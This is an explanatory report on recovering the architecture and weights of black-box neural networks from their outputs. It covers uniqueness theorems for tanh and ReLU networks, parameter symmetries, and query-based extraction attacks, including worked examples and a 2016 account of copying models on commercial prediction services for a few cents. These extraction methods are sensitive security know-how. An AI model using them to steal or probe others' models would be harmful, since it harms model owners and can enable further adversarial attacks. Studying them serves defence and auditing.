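# Reverse-engineering black-box neural networks: recovering architecture and weights from outputs

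## What is hidden in a black-box network, and what recovering it can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. During training, a computer works through examples and adjusts the constants a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. Companies that sell access to a trained network often let customers send inputs and read outputs but keep everything else private. Engineers call such a network a black box. Reverse-engineering it means using its inputs and outputs to work out its structure, the values of its constants, and perhaps how its makers trained it. Fefferman and Markel posed the problem in this form at a conference in 1993, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, and showed that for one common kind of network, perfect knowledge of the outputs is enough in principle to solve it.

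### The hidden parts

Most work on recovery concerns feed-forward networks, in which numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other end without ever looping back. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat a network as a chain of linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Let $h_0$ be the input $x$, and let $h_j$ be the list of numbers that leaves hidden layer $j$. A network with $k$ hidden layers then computes

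$$h_j = \sigma\left(A^{(j)}h_{j-1} + b^{(j)}\right) \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, k, \qquad f(x) = A^{(k+1)}h_k + b^{(k+1)}.$$

Every layer contains an affine map, which multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights $A^{(j)}$ and adds a list of biases $b^{(j)}$. The activation function $\sigma$ is applied between these maps, to each number separately. A neuron is one row of a hidden layer's matrix, together with its bias and the activation that follows. One common activation function is ReLU, which returns max(x, 0), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

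The architecture consists of the number of layers, the width of each layer (how many neurons it has), the activation function, and any constraints on the weights. A fully connected network has no such constraints, so a list of widths describes it. A 10-20-5 network takes in ten numbers, has one hidden layer of 20 neurons and returns five numbers. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, slide one small filter across the whole picture. This is also multiplication by a matrix, but most of the matrix's entries are zero and the rest repeat.

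The parameters are the values of the weights and biases. Even the small 10-20-5 network has 325 of them, 220 in the hidden layer and 105 in the output layer.

The training settings are also hidden, including the optimisation algorithm, the number of examples per training step and the choice of data. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) coined the term "model attributes" for both these settings and the details of the architecture. Examples include whether a network has a certain type of layer and which half of a dataset its makers trained it on.

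A network's outputs depend only on its architecture and parameters, so training settings affect them only through the parameters. If two training procedures produced the same parameters, no query could tell them apart. Training also involves chance, so the same settings give different parameters each time. Outputs can therefore provide only statistical evidence about training, based on patterns that one procedure tends to produce and another does not.

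### What a query returns

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A query is one chosen input and the model's output for it. In their survey of model stealing, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) contrast black-box access with white-box access, where the attacker already knows the architecture and parameters, and call anything in between "grey box". By that definition, the attack of Carlini and colleagues is grey-box because it requires knowing the architecture in advance, although they describe their access to the network as black-box.

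How much a query reveals depends on the form of the output. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses. Its last layer computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class, say 2, 1 and 0. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities reveal less than the logits, because softmax cancels any constant that all the scores share. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would have given the same probabilities. A ranking (cat, dog, horse) also omits the distances between the classes. A hard label ("cat") gives only the top class, and it stays the same under most small changes to the picture, so an attacker learns from it mainly near the border between two classes.

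Real services fall at various points on this scale. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also lists intermediate cases, such as returning the top label with its score, or the scores of the few most likely classes. When *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* appeared in 2016, most commercial prediction services returned confidence values wherever the model supported them. Numerical precision matters too. Carlini and colleagues assume that the target network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and that nobody rounds or filters the result. They also assume that they can submit any numbers as input, including inputs that don't look like real pictures.

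Someone who can get near the machine can also use timing, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions to recover a network. Jagielski and colleagues describe earlier work in which Batina's group extracted networks of more or less any depth by monitoring a microprocessor's power use. This report covers recovery from queries, not from physical measurements like these.

### Reasons for trying

The most obvious reason to copy a network is to save money. A good network is expensive to build because someone has to collect the data, train many trial versions to find settings that work, and then pay for the final training run. Someone with a copy also avoids usage fees and daily limits. Oliynyk and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which the attacker wants only a novel architecture to train on another task.

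*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes this kind of theft from reconnaissance, in which the attacker copies a model to prepare for a further attack. That attack usually involves an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. The most effective ways of making one need the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to each part of the input. Ordinary queries do not return gradients, so the attacker can compute them on the copy and hope that the resulting input also fools the original. Privacy is also at risk. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which attackers with white-box access reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, and they note the risk that a language model can reveal sensitive text such as credit card numbers.

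Reverse-engineering a network can also serve benign purposes. Oh and colleagues note that adversarial alterations can hide the faces in a photograph from automatic recognisers, and that this works better for someone who knows more about the recogniser. In a later book chapter, also called *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Schiele and Fritz (2019) present the task as diagnosis. Much research on interpreting AI assumes that the person examining a model owns it, but an outside auditor may only be able to query it. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, see a parallel in neuroscience, where experimenters can record the output of some brain cells but not others, and must infer the strength of the connections between them.

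### Four goals

These motives call for different things, and "recovering the network" can mean any of four.

The most modest kind of recovery is predicting a network's attributes, such as its activation function or number of layers, which reveals none of its weights even if every prediction is right. Each attribute is chosen from a fixed set of options, and the predictions are judged by how often they are right compared with guessing. Oh and colleagues do this with a metamodel, a classifier that takes another network's outputs and predicts its attributes.

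Another goal is to imitate the target's behaviour. The attacker collects the target's answers to many inputs and trains a substitute model on them. Jagielski and colleagues judge a substitute by its accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly, and its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. The two measures differ when the target makes mistakes. If the target is right 90% of the time, a substitute that is always right has 90% fidelity, and one with perfect fidelity has 90% accuracy. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with a target drawn as a straight line that should separate crosses from dots but leaves two of each on the wrong side. A slightly tilted line that makes the same four mistakes has high fidelity, while a line that sorts every point correctly has better accuracy but lower fidelity. A thief would prefer accuracy, while someone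 planning a further attack would prefer fidelity.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester picks. Jagielski and colleagues tested how high it can go when the attacker knows practically everything. They labelled a training set with a target's answers, trained on it ten times, and measured how often the resulting networks agreed. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, on which the base accuracy was 90%. When they kept the starting weights and the order of the examples the same, so that only irregularities in the graphics hardware could make the networks differ, agreement was 93.7% on test pictures and 65.7% on random noise. When these varied too, it was 93.4% and 60.2%. They conclude that even an attacker with the exact training set could not do better than about 93.4%.

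That figure is for one dataset and one training procedure. In the same work, a substitute for a classifier of house-number photographs reached 97.6% fidelity after 4,000 queries. The drop on random noise is more informative, because it shows that substitutes agree with the target on inputs like those both were trained on, and less on other inputs.

Functionally equivalent extraction requires the copy to match the original network's output on every possible input, likely or not. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard (no known method is efficient in all cases), even for someone who has both sets of weights. Computer arithmetic also rounds, so Carlini and colleagues use a definition with tolerances. Two networks $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if $|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon$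 for at least a share $1 - \delta$ of those inputs. Their attack, which takes its approach from cryptanalysis (code-breaking), aims to make both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ tiny.

The last goal is to recover the parameters themselves. This is stricter than functional equivalence, which only requires the outputs to match. For example, adding a neuron that never contributes to the output changes a network's architecture but not its behaviour. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) accordingly defines functional equivalence to cover two networks with different architectures as well as two parameter settings of the same architecture. Conversely, two networks with the same architecture and parameters always behave identically.

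### Recovery up to symmetry

Jagielski and colleagues call exact recovery of the original weights a "strawman". Better methods would not help, because many different sets of weights give exactly the same outputs. A change to the parameters that leaves every output the same is called a symmetry.

The smallest possible case shows the problem. Let a network consist of a single ReLU neuron with incoming weight 3, bias −1 and outgoing weight 2, so that it computes 2·ReLU(3x − 1). Now divide the incoming weight and the bias by 3, and multiply the outgoing weight by 3. The new network computes 6·ReLU(x − 1/3), and for every x

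2·ReLU(3x − 1) = 6·ReLU(x − 1/3).

At x = 1 both sides equal 4, and below x = 1/3 both are zero. The graph is flat up to 1/3 and then rises with slope 6. Queries can reveal only the position of the bend and the slope. The position of the bend gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight. The slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, which could be 3 and 2, 1 and 6, or 12 and ½.

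The same rescaling works on any hidden neuron of any ReLU network. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to positive homogeneity, meaning that ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every c > 0. The multiplier c must be positive because a negative one would make the neuron activate on the opposite side of its bend.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer is also a symmetry, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 20 neurons can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

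Networks with tanh lack the rescaling symmetry because doubling the input to tanh does not double its output. They have sign flips instead. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Combining sign flips with reordering the neurons gives a layer of ten tanh neurons 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions, whose weights differ only in order and sign. A ReLU neuron has a continuous range of equivalents, so the size of any single weight is meaningless until someone fixes a scale.

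An attacker loses nothing by recovering an equivalent version of the network, since all equivalent versions behave identically. But anyone who wants to check the recovered network against the original must first match up the order of the neurons and their scales or signs.

Some components leave far more freedom in the weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the known cases. If two layers have no activation function between them, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged. The outputs therefore determine only the product of the two weight matrices, and recovering individual weights requires a nonlinearity. Similarly, in the attention mechanism of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product.

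Individual ReLU networks can also have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes how these arise. A neuron's total may be negative for every possible input, so it never switches on and small changes to its weights have no effect. Or two neurons in neighbouring layers may never be active at the same time, which leaves the weight between them free to vary because the later neuron outputs zero whenever the earlier one sends a signal. The paper's experiments suggest that such hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper and rarer as the layers and the input get wider together. These experiments used networks with random starting weights, and training may change these trends.

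## When outputs determine a network uniquely

If two networks with unrelated weights could give the same output for every input, no number of queries would show which one produced the outputs. In 1990, the neural-network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether networks that behave identically always differ only by trivial changes, such as the order of their neurons. Within four years, mathematicians had proved that this is true for most tanh networks, first with one hidden layer and then with any number.

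### One hidden layer

Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, build intuition with a single neuron. Suppose a network computes c·tanh(bx), and someone who knows this function exactly wants to find b and c. Near zero, tanh(x) is x − x³/3 plus smaller terms, so

$$c\tanh(bx) = cb\,x - \frac{cb^3}{3}x^3 + \dots$$

The function determines both coefficients, and therefore cb and cb³. If these are 6 and 24, dividing the second by the first gives b² = 4. Then either b = 2 and c = 3, or b = −2 and c = −3, which is the sign flip that every tanh neuron allows. A linear activation has no cubic term, so the function would determine only the product cb.

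Héctor Sussmann proved the corresponding result for a whole hidden layer of tanh neurons in 1992. His theorem requires that no neuron is redundant. A neuron is redundant if its outgoing weights are all zero, or if its incoming weights are all zero, which makes its output constant. It is also redundant if its incoming weights and bias equal another neuron's or are the exact negatives of them, because the two neurons could merge into one. Two networks without redundant neurons that compute the same function must have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to order and sign.

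The reason is a property of tanh that Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, call the independence property. If neurons tanh(b₁x + β₁), tanh(b₂x + β₂) and so on all have non-zero b, and no two match up to sign, then a weighted sum of them can be constant only if all the multipliers are zero. When two networks give the same output for every input, the difference between them is a constant weighted sum of tanh neurons, so each neuron in the first network must cancel against a matching neuron in the second.

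The independence property isn't specific to tanh, and Albertini and Sontag extended the uniqueness result to other activation functions. They also proved a version for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed their outputs back to one another over time. For those networks, the network's outputs essentially determine the activation function too.

### Fefferman's theorem for deeper networks

Subtraction is less useful with two or more hidden layers, because the later neurons of the two networks receive different functions as inputs. Charles Fefferman found another method, which he and Markel sketched at the 1993 conference. He gave the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994).

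Fefferman's networks are fully connected and apply the activation σ(x) = tanh(x/2) at every layer, including the output. Halving x only changes the scale of the weights and biases. The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions, which Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, restate as follows:

- Every bias is non-zero, and no two biases in the same layer have the same absolute value.
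- Every weight is non-zero.
- If one neuron sends its output to two neurons in a layer of width D, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100D².

If two such networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same widths, and the same weights and biases, up to the order of the neurons and changes of sign. This result doesn't require the architecture to be known beforehand.

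Fefferman and Markel give two examples to show why some conditions are necessary. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant, so the number of layers can't be determined from it. In the other example, two neurons in the same layer have identical biases and incoming weights. They always produce the same number, so the next layer depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 3 and 4 would have the same effect as 5 and 2.

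Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the conditions with probability one. But Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that engineers often use networks with missing connections or zero biases, and Fefferman's theorem covers neither. A convolutional layer, for example, violates the conditions because many of its weights are zero.

### Reading the layers from the poles

The proof works by giving the network complex numbers as inputs. Fefferman looks at one output and sets all the inputs except one to zero, which leaves a function of a single number t. The network's formula still makes sense for complex t, and by complex analysis, the function's values for real t determine its values for complex t. Two networks with the same outputs for real t must therefore have the same outputs for complex t.

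On the real line, tanh stays between −1 and 1. In the complex plane, σ(x) grows without limit as x approaches πi, −πi, 3πi or any other odd multiple of πi. Points of this kind are poles. A first-layer neuron σ(wt + b) therefore has poles where wt + b is an odd multiple of πi:

$$t = \frac{(2m+1)\pi i - b}{w}, \qquad m = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

The poles of a neuron tanh((wt + b)/2) are evenly spaced along a vertical line in the complex plane. They are 2π/|w| apart and have real part −b/w. For example, tanh((2t + 1)/2), which has weight 2 and bias 1, has poles at ((2m + 1)πi − 1)/2 for every integer m, so they are π apart and have real part −½. The spacing gives |w| = 2, and if w is 2, the real part gives b = 1. A neuron with weight −2 and bias −1 has exactly the same poles, so the poles determine the weight and bias up to a joint sign change.

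*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) uses poles to explain why tanh has the independence property. Among neurons whose poles lie on the same vertical line, the one with the largest weight has the pole closest to the real line. No other neuron has a pole there to cancel it, so a sum of such neurons has at least one pole and can't be constant.

A second-layer neuron has a more complicated pattern. Let t₀ be a pole of one first-layer neuron. Close to t₀, that neuron's output behaves like A/(t − t₀) for some constant A. The second-layer neuron multiplies this by a weight w, adds the contributions of the other neurons and its bias, and applies σ. Writing g(t) for everything that stays finite near t₀, its poles are the solutions of

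$$\frac{wA}{t - t_0} + g(t) = (2m+1)\pi i.$$

The left side becomes arbitrarily large as t approaches t₀, so there is a solution for every large m, and the solutions approach t₀ as m grows. For the neuron worked out above, A equals 1. If a second-layer neuron receives this neuron's output with weight 3, the pole for m = 10 lies about 0.045 from t₀ and the pole for m = 100 about 0.0048 away. Second-layer poles therefore accumulate at every pole of a first-layer neuron, and third-layer poles accumulate at second-layer poles in the same way.

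The points where the extended output breaks down determine the network's depth. The first round discards all of these points except those where others accumulate, and each later round does the same to the points that remain. Each round removes one layer, beginning with the output layer, so the number of rounds needed to remove every point is the number of layers. Fefferman and Markel illustrate this with a picture of three kinds of singular point, which means two hidden layers and an output layer.

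The first layer's poles are the last points to disappear. They form one arithmetic progression for each neuron, so the number of progressions gives the layer's width, and their spacing and position give its weights and biases. At the second layer's poles near t₀, the values of 1/(t − t₀) are almost evenly spaced, though the poles themselves are not, and the spacing approaches 2π/|wA|. In the example, the spacing approaches 2π/3 and A is already known from the first layer, so the weight w must be 3 or −3. Counting these progressions gives the second layer's width. Finding the biases and signs takes more work, after which the procedure moves to the next layer.

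The condition on weight ratios helps separate overlapping arithmetic progressions of poles. The odd integers and the even integers are two progressions, but together they form a single one, the set of all integers. The poles of two neurons could combine in a similar way and look like those of one neuron. The integers and the multiples of √2 cannot be confused like this. Excluding ratios that are simple fractions limits the overlaps.

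Another difficulty is that two neurons in the same layer may have a pole at the same point, and their effects on the next layer may cancel. The output can then have no singularity at that point. This is rare, but the three conditions don't exclude it, so the full proof uses a more careful definition of the sets of singular points.

### Why the proof is not an attack

Fefferman assumes that the output is known exactly for every real input. An attacker has only a finite number of rounded outputs, and infinitely many networks fit any finite set of outputs. The attacker would also have to work out the outputs for complex-valued inputs, which prediction services do not accept.

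Extending measured data into the complex plane magnifies errors enormously. Adding a small ripple, 10⁻⁶·cos(20t), to the output of the worked neuron changes that output by at most a millionth for real t. At the height of the neuron's nearest poles, π/2 above and below the real line, the ripple reaches about 22 million. Measurements accurate to a millionth therefore can't distinguish the original output from the rippled one, even though the two functions are very different in the region the proof relies on.

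Vlačić and Bölcskei state that their uniqueness theorems describe how equivalent networks relate to one another but do not provide a procedure for building one. Exact uniqueness theorems also do not show whether two networks with only approximately equal outputs have similar weights. Researchers study that question separately under the name inverse stability.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) traces research on model extraction back to Fefferman. But its attack doesn't work on his tanh networks, because it relies on the sharp bends that ReLU neurons produce and tanh neurons don't.

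### Weaker conditions and other activation functions

Fefferman and Markel suggested extending the theorem by finding the weakest sufficient conditions and by studying activations other than tanh. In their 2019 paper, Vlačić and Bölcskei began with a condition that is necessary for uniqueness with any activation function. The network must have no clones, which are neurons in the same layer with the same incoming weights and bias.

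For some activations this condition is not enough. The clipped ReLU equals zero below 0, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there. Writing it as ρ, it satisfies

$$\rho(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2t - 1).$$

The first term on the right produces the lower half of the slope and the second produces the upper half. One neuron can therefore be replaced by two, one of those by two more, and so on. The outputs can't determine how many neurons there are, even though none of them are clones.

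Vlačić and Bölcskei constructed activation functions for which forbidding clones is sufficient for uniqueness at any depth. These functions can be made arbitrarily close to tanh, or even to the clipped ReLU. Forbidding clones is not sufficient for the clipped ReLU itself, so a tiny change in the activation function can determine whether the weights are unique.

Vlačić and Bölcskei's 2020 paper resolved the problem for tanh itself. It proved that, under two conditions, two tanh networks with the same outputs differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips. Every neuron must contribute to the output through some path, and no two neurons with the same sources may have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other. The paper dropped the earlier requirements that every possible connection be present, that biases be non-zero, and that weight ratios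 avoid simple fractions. It also allowed connections to skip layers.

This result comes from asking which networks output zero for every input. Once every redundancy that comes from adding up neurons within a layer has been removed, uniqueness holds if and only if no remaining non-trivial network outputs zero everywhere. ReLU fails this test because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The expression ReLU(t) − ReLU(ReLU(t)) is therefore zero for every t, even though its two terms come from different layers. As a result, a ReLU network can have an extra layer that doesn't change its outputs.

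Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, prove a more limited result for a fixed architecture. They consider networks with one output, at least two neurons in the last hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. A 10-8-5-1 network qualifies, but the 10-20-5 network of the previous section does not. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling among almost all networks of that architecture. The outputs need to match only on a bounded open region of inputs.

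The theorem guarantees only that at least one such network exists, so it is much weaker than Fefferman's result, which covers nearly all tanh networks. It still shows that reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the outputs of every network with that architecture. An individual network may also allow other changes that preserve its outputs, such as the hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues describe.

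The proof replaces poles with folds, the places where the slope of the output changes. A first-layer neuron's fold is the flat surface where its total input is zero, and the surface's position determines the neuron's weights and bias up to scale. A second-layer neuron's fold is made of flat pieces and can bend where it crosses a first-layer fold. If the folds don't cross enough, nobody can tell which layer each one came from.

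Phuong and Lampert therefore construct a network with many crossings. With three hidden layers, for example, each first-layer fold bends a second-layer fold, which in turn bends a third-layer fold. That chain is possible only if the first fold belongs to the first layer. They also ensure that at least one neuron in every layer is active for every input, because an inactive layer would hide the folds of earlier layers. After identifying the first layer, they remove it and repeat the argument.

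Unlike poles, folds occur at real inputs, so someone sending ordinary queries can search for them. Rolnick and Körding use folds in a recovery algorithm.

### Given examples and chosen queries

Even when the weights are unique, finding them may take too long. The time needed depends greatly on who chooses the inputs. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and three neurons. Two hidden neurons feed one output neuron, and each neuron returns +1 or −1 depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any choice of weights and thresholds reproduces a given list of inputs and correct answers is NP-complete.

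Blum and Rivest proved it by encoding another hard problem, set splitting, as a training set. The task in set splitting is to divide a collection of objects into two parts so that no group on a given list lies entirely in one part. They give each object its own input position. An input with a single 1 represents the object at that position and has the answer −1. An input with 1s at the positions of all the objects in a group represents that group and has the answer +1. The input of all zeros also has the answer +1.

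Each hidden neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary. In the main case, the two boundaries must cut off every object from the all-zero input without cutting off any group. The objects cut off by the first boundary form one part, and the remaining objects form the other. If a whole group were in one part, the boundary that cut off its members would also cut off the group's point, because the members' weights add up. So correct weights would solve the splitting problem. Six extra examples, using three extra inputs, rule out the other ways the output neuron could combine the boundaries.

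Blum and Rivest's NP-completeness result uses examples that are fixed in advance and chosen to be difficult, but an attacker with black-box access can choose new inputs after seeing earlier outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore think the result is unlikely to hinder the attacker.

Eric Baum showed in 1991 how much choosing the inputs can help. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, explain and test his algorithm on threshold networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm starts with two inputs that produce different outputs, so some hidden neuron's boundary must cross the straight line between them. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still produce different outputs, and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the crossing point to about a millionth of the original distance. With n inputs, n points on the same boundary are enough to calculate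 the neuron's weights up to scale. To find these points, the algorithm makes small sideways moves and searches for the boundary again. Once it has the hidden neurons, it finds the output weights efficiently by linear programming.

Baum proved that for networks with up to four hidden neurons, this method runs in polynomial time and very likely produces a copy that is right on nearly all inputs of the kind found in the examples. There is no such guarantee for larger networks, because several boundaries may lie between the same two inputs and the search may keep finding the same one.

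The method did much better on random networks than in this worst case. In five trials on networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, Baum and Lang found at least 197 boundaries each time, and the copies were at least 98% accurate. Ordinary training from examples had already failed on smaller networks. With 200 inputs and 30 hidden neurons, a network trained for 150 hours fitted only 90% of its training data, whereas the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half.

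A method can produce a highly accurate copy without fully recovering the network. Baum and Lang tested their method on a network with 200 hidden neurons that determines whether a 200-digit binary input contains an odd or even number of 1s. The method found only 46 of the 200 boundaries, but the copy was 99.7% accurate because random inputs usually contain about a hundred 1s, and the missing boundaries matter only for inputs with many more or fewer.

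## Treating the hidden quantities as unknowns in equations

A network's weights are fixed numbers in a formula, so every query gives an equation that those numbers must satisfy. An attacker who knows the form of the formula can collect enough answers and try to solve for the weights. The difficulty depends on the formula and on how much of the output the service returns.

### Linear classifiers from labels alone

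A linear classifier is a single threshold neuron, which checks whether a weighted total of its inputs is high enough. It has only one flat boundary, so a search like Baum's cannot find the wrong one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used such a search to recover the weights from hard labels. They had spam filters in mind and assumed the spammer sees only whether a message gets through.

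Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The attacker starts with a positive point, (0, 0), and a negative one, (−1, 0). Only x₁ differs between them, so its weight must be positive, and a binary search between the two points finds the boundary at (−0.5, 0). Doubling both weights and the constant wouldn't change any label, so the attacker can't recover the overall scale and can set the weight of x₁ to 1. The total is zero at the boundary, so the constant is 0.5. Lowering x₁ by one more unit, to −1.5, brings the total to −1. The attacker then varies x₂ until the label flips, at x₂ = −0.5. Changing x₂ by −0.5 raised the total by 1, so its weight is −2. Each additional input variable needs one more search.

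Lowd and Meek's attacker wants the filter's weights in order to find the smallest change that gets a message through. Real spam filters mostly use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, which an attacker can't vary in small steps. Deciding whether one such feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. To see why, suppose the threshold and all the other weights are whole numbers, and this feature's weight is a small fraction. The feature matters only if some selection of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a selection is a well-known hard problem.

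Lowd and Meek proved that the spammer can still succeed with a simple procedure that keeps undoing changes or replacing two changes with one. If every change counts equally, the procedure ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the procedure never found a first feature that flipped the label. In more than half of the remaining runs, it came within 17% of the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer tried.

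### Logistic regression in d + 1 queries

Probabilities make the problem much easier. Logistic regression computes the same kind of weighted total as a linear classifier and passes it through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}.$$

The sigmoid has an inverse, so the attacker can undo it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

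The left side is a number the attacker can calculate, and the right side is linear in the unknowns. With d inputs there are d weights and one constant β, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues built their simplest attack on this. For the classifier above, with w = (1, −2) and β = 0.5, three queries give:

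| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ + β = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. This time the equations also determine the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights would have changed the probabilities.

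Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on logistic regressions trained on various datasets. It took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The attacker's cost doesn't depend on how much data went into training, which is awkward for a company that hopes to recover a large training bill through small fees per prediction.

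Rounding the answers weakens the attack only a little. If the service in the example returned only two decimals (0.62, 0.82 and 0.18), the same calculation would give weights of about 1.03 and −2.01 and a constant of 0.49. In tests on classifiers with more than two classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

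### Adding a hidden layer

This simplification doesn't work for a network with a hidden layer. The attacker can still convert the probabilities back to logits, up to a constant that all the logits share. But each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, and the attacker sees only the sum, so they can't undo each neuron's activation function separately. The unknown outgoing weights also multiply expressions that contain the unknown incoming weights, so the equations are no longer linear and no formula gives the solution.

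Tramèr and colleagues solve the equations approximately by training a copy of the target model on the target's output probabilities instead of correct labels. They use gradient descent, which starts from guessed weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the mismatch between the copy's outputs and the target's. For a multi-class logistic regression, the mismatch plus a small penalty on large weights has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches. With a hidden layer, there may be several low points, and gradient descent can stop at one where the copy does not match the target.

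Their main example is a network that predicts the race recorded for each person in the Adult census dataset. It has 105 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 5 classes, so the hidden layer has 105 × 20 + 20 = 2,120 unknowns and the output layer has 20 × 5 + 5 = 105, or 2,225 altogether. The researchers measured the copy's fidelity on people left out of the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible values.

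| Queries | Agreement on held-out people | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Each answer contains five probabilities that sum to 1, so it supplies four independent equations. Even the smallest query budget gave about twice as many equations as unknowns, but the copy was still wrong on about one in eighteen uniformly sampled inputs. Unlike with linear systems, counting equations is not a reliable guide to whether there are enough answers to recover this model. None of the runs took much more than three minutes on a laptop.

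These percentages do not show that the copy has the target's weights, even up to symmetry. As with Baum and Lang's odd-or-even network, a copy can choose the right class almost everywhere without matching the target internally. Later cryptanalytic attacks on ReLU networks recover weights far more precisely because they locate where each neuron's output bends instead of relying on gradient descent.

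The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, since writing down the 2,225 unknowns requires knowing that there are 20 hidden neurons. If some detail is missing, Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying each plausible option and keeping the one whose copy best predicts fresh answers. This needs no extra queries because every attempt can use the same answers. It works when the list of options is short, and a metamodel can also supply the missing details.

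Sometimes the unknowns include the training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples, so those examples appear in the formula. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model around 20 pictures of handwritten digits and treated the pixels and weights as 1,490 unknowns. They solved 50,000 equations and recovered recognisable versions of the pictures.

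### Commercial services in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two online services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Amazon's service used logistic regression, but by default it first replaced each numeric input with indicators showing which of several ranges the number fell in. It did not disclose the boundaries of these ranges, so the researchers found them by varying one input at a time and looking for jumps in the output. Amazon also accepted queries with missing inputs and treated them as zeros, which made it easy to isolate one unknown at a time. Copying a model trained on the Adult data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Copying a digit classifier that didn't transform its inputs took 650 queries and cost 7 cents. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

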